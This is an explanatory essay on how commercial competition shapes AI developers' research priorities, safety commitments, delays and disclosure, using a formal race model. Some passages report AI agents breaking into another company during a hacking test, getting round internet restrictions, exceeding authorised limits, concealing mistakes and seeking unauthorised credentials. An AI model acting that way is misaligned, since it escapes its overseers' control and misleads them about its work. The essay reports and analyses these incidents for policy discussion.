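On 3 December 2026, Brockman told staff in a memo, which Bloomberg saw and first reported, that OpenAI's most important business metric would be revenue instead of the number of weekly users. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, quotes him as calling user numbers "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". He said one reason for the change was the company's planned stock-market listing, because investors would examine its results more closely.

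On the same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown since the end of September and was about 20 per cent below the company's own target. The newspaper attributed much of this to a slow start for GPT-6.2, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*.

Brockman's exact measure was "time-discounted revenue", meaning expected future revenue, reduced more the longer it will take to arrive. It plays the same role as r in the small model. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $100 million due in two years is worth about $83 million today. At 50 per cent, it is worth about $44 million. The measure therefore allows long-term research if the rate is low, but rules out most of it if the rate is high.

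Other parts of the memo suggest a high one. Brockman wrote that two years is "an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for a shorter period, such as six months. He made exceptions for some long-term investments, including drug development. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, he also said OpenAI's most sustained investment would be in keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier. OpenAI expects those models to be the main basis of its revenue for the next two years.

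Research on general reasoning models is therefore fairly safe under this policy. Research on an idea that might replace them in five years is less safe, because it won't bring in revenue soon and isn't among the exceptions Brockman named. Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests that staff will propose fewer such ideas. It is too soon after the memo to know whether they do.

The new metric could also free up compute for research if OpenAI now uses less of it to attract free users. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in December, and only about 100 million of them paid for a subscription. Under the old metric, a team could justify using a lot of compute to attract people who might never pay. In Brockman's example, quoted in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, the same compute could bring in more users in one region or more future revenue in another,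 and he wanted staff to choose the revenue.

But Brockman described a different use for savings when he wrote that the more efficient OpenAI became, the more compute it could "put … to revenue-generating purposes". The small model leads to the same conclusion, because serving customers more efficiently raises the return on each chip that serves them.

### What happened to OpenAI's exploratory research

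Competition had probably already affected how OpenAI trained its models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had more compute by then. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had begun to get better results from post-training but did not yet know how to do it on a much larger scale. Learning how would have taken more time, and pressure from competitors probably led OpenAI not to wait. This explanation is an inference from outside the company.

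Some researchers who left OpenAI have complained about the range of work it would support. Jerry Tworek, who had helped lead its work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 and said he wanted to explore research that was hard to do there. The next month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of longer-term research. Current and former employees told the newspaper that researchers on projects outside language models often received too little compute to test their ideas, and that the image and video teams felt neglected.

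Chen rejected this, telling the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment. Epoch estimates that serving alone took about half of the compute in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. Chen may have been counting only the compute left after serving, or the split may have changed by 2026. Either way, a manager can reasonably call work on better language models "foundational" while a researcher who wants to try something else finds no room for it.

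This evidence suggests that OpenAI's research grew overall but narrowed in range. The clearest losses were in video and in methods far from language models. Work on reasoning, coding and drug discovery did better. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for the life sciences.

### Anthropic's early bet on coding

Anthropic has launched far fewer products than OpenAI, and as of March 2026 it had stayed out of audio, image and video generation. It concentrated on coding and business customers, which brought much of its growth, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

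Coding is also useful to an AI developer because its own researchers spend much of their time writing programs. A model that writes better code is worth more to customers and speeds up the developer's next experiments. Holmström and Milgrom's tasks would then not compete with each other, and paying customers would encourage research instead of displacing it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that the company thinks it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

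This overlap may be the best explanation for how Anthropic's revenue and research could grow so fast together. It also favours research that serves both purposes, such as studies of how agents handle long programming tasks and work on making models cheaper to run. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, while the company preserved its margins. A new way of generating music would serve neither purpose. Anthropic never had much exploratory work of that kind to cut, and its customers gave it no reason to start.

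### Deployment companies

Selling a model to a business is easier than getting its staff to use it well. Someone has to learn how the business works, connect the model to the company's records and software, and check the results. In early 2026, OpenAI formed partnerships with private equity and consulting firms to do this work for customers of Frontier, its platform for business agents.

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each set up a separate deployment company with outside investors. Engineers from these companies work inside a client's business and adapt the developer's model to particular jobs. Private equity firms are useful partners because they own many businesses that could become customers.

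A separate company for client work limits the competition for staff, because its investors help pay for the engineers and the developer doesn't have to send its own researchers. The competition for compute remains, since every successful project creates another heavy user of the model.

Deploying models for clients may also change what researchers study. Engineers who see an agent repeatedly fail to process insurance claims have good reason to ask the laboratory for a model that can do it, and the client will pay for the improvement. If no client notices a failure, nobody presses the researchers to fix it. It is still unknown whether this has changed either company's research, because the deployment companies are so new.

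### Google and Meta

Google had billions of users before it had a chatbot, and it has added Gemini to its search engine, email, office software and phones. It released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and added it to Search the same day. A search engine answers so many questions that even a small cost per answer adds up, and many answers earn little or nothing. Google therefore has a strong reason to study small, fast models. One way to make them is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

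Google DeepMind also has to share its parent's chips with cloud customers and with the systems that choose videos and advertisements. Epoch AI's first guess is that Google's and Meta's laboratories each use about half of their parent's compute. The other uses make money today, so even a laboratory inside a rich company has to compete with paying customers for chips. Google DeepMind has still kept up a wide range of work, including AlphaGenome and its generator of interactive worlds. It seems to have added product work without replacing its exploratory research, although outsiders can't see the projects that Google turned down.

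Meta is the clearest case of a company cutting exploratory research. In 2013 it set up FAIR, a laboratory for fundamental research, under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. After its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, in charge. FAIR became part of the new organisation. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and from its AI product and infrastructure teams, but spared the new group building its next large models.

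Meta probably moved staff from exploration to its main model because it feared falling behind OpenAI and Google. Paying AI customers can't have been the main reason, because Meta earned almost all of its money from advertising and gave its Llama models away. Competition can therefore shift staff in this way even at a company that doesn't depend on selling its models.

LeCun left Meta soon afterwards and started AMI Labs to work on world models. He has said that large language models are a dead end for reaching superintelligence, and that Meta's new leaders were fully committed to them. He had a reason to play up the disagreement because he was raising money for a competing approach, but he had already made the same argument for years at Meta. Investors now fund his research, and they will eventually want a return.

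## Does commercial pressure make developers less careful?

The competition that moved Meta's researchers from exploratory work to its main model could also move a developer's staff away from safety work. Testing a finished model and fixing its faults take time, while rivals keep training and selling theirs. But a developer may also lose customers if its model leaks a client's files or breaks into another company's computers. So commercial pressure could make developers either more or less careful, and the effect may depend on the kind of risk.

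### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much care competing teams would take in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so adding safety slows the team by an equal amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

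A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because it matters who built the system only if the system works. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its system is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its choice, the gain equals the loss:

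se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety, s = 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose s = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 per cent. When more teams compete, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety, while the gain in speed is as useful as before.

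Nobody has measured μ or e, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but the model does show which changes would help. If e falls to 0.5, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, and teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of 0.4. Shared ownership could lower e. Google, for example, presumably minds Anthropic's success a little less because it owns part of the company.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams take more risks when they know more about each other. The table gives the risk of disaster for μ = 1 and e = 1.

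| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

The last two rows are equal only because of the values chosen for μ and e. When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e. If it took more care than that, the second team could profitably cut its own safety and overtake it, so the leader takes less care when its lead is smaller.

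This version of the model is probably the closest to the present industry, because developers publish test scores for every AI system they release, though they know much less about the systems their rivals are still training. In November 2026, only five points separated the best systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the Artificial Analysis index. In the model, a lead that small leaves little room for caution.

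### How well the model fits AI companies

Developers give some support to the assumption that safety reduces speed. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on an engineering blog. But safety may reduce speed less than the model assumes. Suppose each unit of safety reduces speed by only k units, because buyers pay for reliability and the extra revenue funds more research. Lowering safety by ε then raises a team's chance of winning by only kε/μ, and the equilibrium becomes s = μ/(kne), again capped at 1. If k is 0.5, five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and two teams choose complete safety.

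The model also assumes that the race ends once, with a single winner. Developers have so far released one model after another and shared the market, so a company that comes second loses some customers and can try again a few months later. Losing therefore does a company less harm, and every developer has a reputation to protect. The industry would look more like the model if one company got AI to do most of its research and left the others behind for good.

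*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, points out that it also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. Most accidents hurt the responsible developer more than its rivals, because its customers leave and its victims may sue. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, as NDTV Profit reported. This incentive to be careful is strong for ordinary accidents but weaker for very large ones, because a company can't lose more than it has. A company also can't easily insure against very large accidents. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

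*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe is. Economists' standard advice for a risky and irreversible investment is to wait, and to wait longer the worse a mistake would be, but that advice fails in this model. To see how this can happen, suppose a developer is certain that if it holds back, a rival will release an equally dangerous system next month. The developer faces the same risk of disaster either way, so its choice depends only on the advantage of being first.

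That reasoning fails if a delay would make the system safer, or if the rival would also wait. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view, common among people who favour racing, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that racers may overestimate what they would win. The case for racing therefore depends a good deal on whether AI companies respond to each other's caution, and one chief executive claims to have seen them do so many times.

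### Does safety sell?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this effect a "Race to the Top". He says many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says the same thing sometimes happens with customers.

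Amodei has an interest in believing this, since it is his justification for building frontier models at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance. Those companies would still have a reason to copy it. More seriously, a leader's example also encourages rivals to speed up, and Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

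The claim about customers is weaker. His own examples suggest that customers will pay for safety that protects themselves, but much less for safety that mainly protects other people. A bank that lets a model read its records has good reason to pay for one that resists manipulation and stays within its instructions. But Anthropic's filters against biological weapons protect the public while inconveniencing buyers, because they also block a lot of legitimate biology. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says competitors sometimes win over customers by advertising more permissive models.

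Safety research shows a similar pattern. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

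| Kind of research | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 24% |
| robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% |
| tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
| safety by design, such as formal proofs of how a system will behave | 3% |
| model organisms (small demonstrations of deception and similar faults) | 1% |
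| safety of several AI systems interacting | 0% |

Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful, so companies would have wanted it even if they didn't care about safety. Delaney and colleagues expected no such commercial push for the last three kinds of research in the table, which together accounted for three papers. They concluded that governments, charities or universities might have to fund this work.

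These figures count only published papers, and companies have reasons to keep some safety research secret. They also end in mid-2024, so companies may have taken up some of the neglected work since. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of founders and staff, which could lead a company to do unprofitable research. Still, the study suggests that commercial pressure affects which safety problems companies work on at least as much as it affects how much safety work they do. In the race model, k would be low for human feedback and close to 1 for safety by design.

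### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company thinks more capable models need. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development, alone if necessary, when it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

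The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may not last.

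The race model helps explain why companies want such exceptions. In a race between two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, each choosing s = 0.5, a team that switches alone to complete safety cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 12.5 per cent. Its rival, still at s = 0.5, wins the rest of the time, so the total risk of disaster falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent, whereas it would fall to zero if both teams switched.

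A company can therefore honestly argue that stopping alone would achieve little. But if every developer has a similar exception, one careless release can allow all the others to lower their standards, and no company's promise binds it when the promise would matter most. Because OpenAI must announce an adjustment, outsiders would at least know that it had used the exception.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the change to Anthropic's policy among the decisions that made him doubt the company. He also listed a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally, and a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei defended the two policies as necessary for flexibility but accepted that Anthropic could have handled the comment better, according to Mowshowitz. In November he wrote that the Race to the Top also works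 from second place, though less powerfully.

Anthropic's change to its policy is good evidence that competition affects what developers will promise. It is weaker evidence that competition affects how they behave, because Anthropic delayed models both before and after dropping the pledge.

### The delays of 2026

The table lists the main things that Anthropic and OpenAI postponed for stated safety reasons in 2026.

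| Developer | What it postponed | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | general release of its Mythos-class models | February to June | the models' skill at cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | some reinforcement learning on its latest models | two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | its agents' attack on another company |
| OpenAI | training and tool use for its most capable models | from late September | an agent that got round internet restrictions |
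| OpenAI | release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | shelved | the model's failure to stay within its authorised limits in tests |
| OpenAI | stock-market listing | until 2027 or later | safety work, according to Altman |
| Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January | no incident, according to Amodei |

In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of the resulting pauses. The Press Trust of India reported the September pause, which followed another escape, and Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a release. No agreement with rivals required OpenAI to take these steps. But they came after its systems had misbehaved, so they show that OpenAI will stop for a failure it has seen and are weaker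 evidence of how it would treat a danger that nobody had yet observed.

The cost of OpenAI's pauses is hard to estimate. According to Brockman, its business revenue doubled in the third quarter despite the August pause. The slow start for GPT-6.2 may explain much of the weak growth that followed, but OpenAI also had no new flagship model to sell in October. GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November, at most about seven weeks later than GPT-6.1 would have.

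The postponed listing is different because it doesn't delay any model. In September, Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He said he was happy to do the necessary work on safety, and with governments and the rest of the industry, as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

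That may well be sincere, but OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, so it also had ordinary reasons to delay publishing a prospectus. OpenAI acted alone here too, since Anthropic went ahead with its own listing two months later. If OpenAI hoped to escape investors' pressure by waiting, it only partly succeeded, because in December Brockman still gave the planned listing as one reason for putting revenue first.

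Anthropic probably lost more by delaying Mythos than by any other delay. It gave the models to a limited set of partners so that they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Amodei estimates that this probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. The delay may have lost fewer sales than its length suggests, because Anthropic was so short of compute that spring that it had to limit its existing customers' use. It might have struggled to serve a demanding new model to everyone. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's safety decisions involved substantial sacrifices but thinks other considerations, some of them not public, left it little choice in several cases.

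In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to slow down. It proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's newly released prospectus that the company would not do the rest on its own. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei promised on the day of the company's listing in November that it would not "bend to either business or political pressure" over the pace of training and release.

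Eleven days later, he announced the delay to pretraining. Anthropic would use the time to protect its model weights against theft and to improve its alignment work, which aims to make models act as their developers intend. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was also moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also has to keep paying for its compute during the delay, although it can use some of that compute to serve customers.

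Tech Trenches is less impressed, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or can check when it starts, and Anthropic decides when its own preparations are good enough. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November as usual. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds were also buying them that day. The post still accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, but how much it hurt Anthropic won't be clear until the company releases its next model or a rival overtakes it.

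Another of Anthropic's new rules suggests roughly how much caution the company thinks competition allows. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, Anthropic waits about a fifth as long as it would accept if its competitors had to wait too. It calls the 14-day rule an experiment, so the period may change.

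### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

Competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or delay new products, because customers then get less choice and may pay more. An agreement to pause training could do both. It would also save the developers billions of dollars they would otherwise spend competing, so a regulator might reasonably suspect their motives.

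An agreement between AI developers to pause training wouldn't necessarily be legal just because it had a good purpose. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, engineers defended a professional rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. A court might treat a pause in AI training more leniently than a ban on price competition, but few companies would want to be the first to test this.

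The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and names competition law as a main obstacle. In the first, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance on when they would all pause. In the third, they share an auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

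Of these, the agreement and the shared auditor seem the most open to legal challenge, since both depend on a promise between competitors. The companies might also have to exchange information about unreleased models, which can make it easier to coordinate prices or launch dates. A developer that pauses on its own runs much less legal risk because it makes no agreement, but it bears the whole commercial cost. Legislation avoids both problems, which gives Amodei a practical reason to ask for it.

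But an American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up at most half of the lead, though waits for several models in a row could use up more.

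## What do developers publish, and what do they keep to themselves?

In the race model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks. AI developers largely decide how much their rivals know, because they choose what to publish. They report test scores for every new model. Company laboratories routinely published their methods in the 2010s, but the leading developers now explain little about how they make their models.

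### What a developer gains and loses by publishing

A developer can publish its research ideas, training methods, data, compute, test results or weights (the trained parameters themselves).

| What it publishes | Possible gains | Possible costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | credit, recruits, outside work that builds on them | rivals use the idea without paying for the failed attempts |
| Training methods | credit, recruits, corrections from outsiders | rivals copy them, and some methods help people misuse models |
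| Data | trust from customers, outside checks for errors | copyright claims, and rivals learn which sources work |
| Compute | trust in claims about cost and energy use | rivals can estimate the developer's budget and plans |
| Test results | sales, trust | bad results put off buyers, and tests of dangerous abilities can give attackers ideas |
| Weights | wide use, outside improvements | lost sales, and the developer can't take the model back after misuse |

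The most capable developer has the most to lose from imitation, because its rivals can learn much more from its work than it can from theirs. Its researchers may still want credit for a paper, and a company that badly needs those researchers may let them publish even though this helps its rivals.

### When publishing attracted researchers

*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) reports interviews with 12 machine-learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Some worked at universities and some at companies, and several had recently moved between the two.

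All the company researchers still cared about publishing. They understood that their employers allowed it in order to attract other researchers and look up to date. One company paid its staff extra for publishing. A few interviewees said a company could slow a paper down but not stop it. Another interviewee had chosen an employer partly because it let staff tell outsiders about their work.

A company that didn't publish could lose standing. Researchers criticised Apple for its silence and often took it as a sign that its machine-learning research hadn't got far. Start-ups were less able to publish, and one interviewee described the chance to publish as the "prize" if the company succeeded.

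These interviews are not a representative sample, because interviewees recommended other interviewees and most would speak only if their employers weren't named. They also show what researchers thought their employers wanted, which may differ from what managers wanted. But they describe a plausible bargain in which companies gave away some ideas in return for scarce staff.

Publishing research could help a developer's competitors. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design that almost all of today's chatbots use. OpenAI used it to build its GPT models, and in 2022 ChatGPT became a threat to Google's search business.

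### How the norm changed

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published a paper on how the model worked but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for spam, impersonation and false news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had made their own version with about $50,000 of computing. The published method was enough for others to repeat the work, so withholding the full model delayed them by only a few months.

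When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it sold access to the model but published a technical report that left out its size, design, data, training method and compute. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

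Developers may withhold part of a model's output even when they sell access to the model. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A rival could have trained its own model on the full text to reason in the same way, a technique called distillation.

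In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also tightened its vetting of papers, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research elsewhere.

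### Did secrecy cost DeepMind its researchers?

If the researchers in the 2016 interviews were right, DeepMind's new publication rules should have made it harder for the company to recruit. Figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff, seem consistent with that. DeepMind made 49 per cent of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, also reports that DeepMind hired about 12 such people worldwide for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed.

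But where people went suggests that the rules were not the main reason they left. In the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, none of which is known for publishing its best methods. Anthropic, the most popular destination, hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025. DeepMind staff told Nolan about other reasons to leave, including large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, and frustration with Google's position in the race. A former engineer said people who had joined an AI research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google.

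Some researchers still leave for more freedom, but those who start their own companies don't necessarily publish more, as Ineffable Intelligence shows. A company can now apparently recruit excellent people with money, compute and a good chance of working on the best model, so it has less need to let them publish.

### What the Transparency Index measures

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what companies disclose. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many uses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and compute; 30 cover the model and its tests; and the rest cover how people use it and with what effects. A company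 gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Companies disclosed least about their training data, compute, and the use and effects of their models. They disclosed more about test results, but often too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much a high score reflects ability rather than exposure to the answers during training.

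Developers publish system cards with new models. A card describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, sometimes over more than a hundred pages, but it usually gives much more detail about how the model behaved than about how the developer trained it.

The average score on the index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The recent fall exaggerates the change in transparency, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added new companies. The 2024 index covered only companies that submitted a report on themselves. In 2025, Wan and colleagues wrote the reports for six companies that hadn't submitted one, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

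Still, some of the decline is real. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, although changes in the indicators also affect these comparisons. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, disclosed the compute and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and were the bottom two in 2025.

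These scores also describe old models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so they are not a precise account of practice at the end of 2026.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on incentives across the industry. The large differences between companies support this, but customers also seem to matter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to businesses about five times as many points as the others on data, compute and other inputs. A bank may want to know whether a model's training data could get it sued, and a supplier such as IBM can win the contract by telling the bank. IBM, which scored 95, also has fewer secrets that OpenAI or Google would want to copy.

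But selling to businesses is not enough to make a company open. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and was in the middle group. So were the four other companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. That seems likely, because most customers of a leading developer choose it for what its models can do.

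### What law and investors bring into the open

The law now requires some disclosure. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. Developers must also keep more detailed technical documents, which the AI Office can request but rivals and the public can't. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to issue a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

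None of these laws requires developers to publish a recipe that a rival could follow. They also let developers decide whether to disclose many failures. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which models had, among other things, concealed mistakes, sought unauthorised credentials or uploaded files to the public internet. OpenAI described the disclosure as voluntary, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes a task from a broad instruction and a person mainly reviews the result. Both companies were trying to influence a debate about regulation, so they had a reason to appear candid. But OpenAI's incidents were embarrassing enough that a company interested only in its image might not have disclosed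 them.

Stock-market rules require companies that go public to disclose their finances. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed its compute contracts and its spending on research and on serving customers, which outsiders had previously had to estimate. But investors mainly need to know whether the company can pay its bills, so a prospectus can leave out the training data and the most valuable technical secrets.

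### The 722 manuscripts

Developers increasingly publish what a model has produced while keeping the model itself private. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It didn't disclose the model's design, its training data or the cost per problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. In 2026 it moved from competition problems to open research questions, publishing a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May and ten more results in August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September it claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

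On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model that customers couldn't yet use. They cover 372 groups of related results, selected from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Some manuscripts contain alternative proofs or consequences of the same result, so dividing 722 by 4,000 doesn't give the model's success rate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

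OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians that it had helped create at the Institute for Advanced Study. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind each result, and not to use such breakthroughs as marketing. OpenAI followed part of this advice.

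| Published | Withheld |
|---|---|
| the manuscripts and later corrections | the model and its name |
| ten summaries of the model's reasoning | the prompts |
| an average estimate of compute | compute for each problem |
| the number of problems attempted | the problems it failed to solve |
| computer-checkable versions of many proofs | |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model didn't solve, because they would show what the model can't do. He also said people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can repeat the work with the model (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

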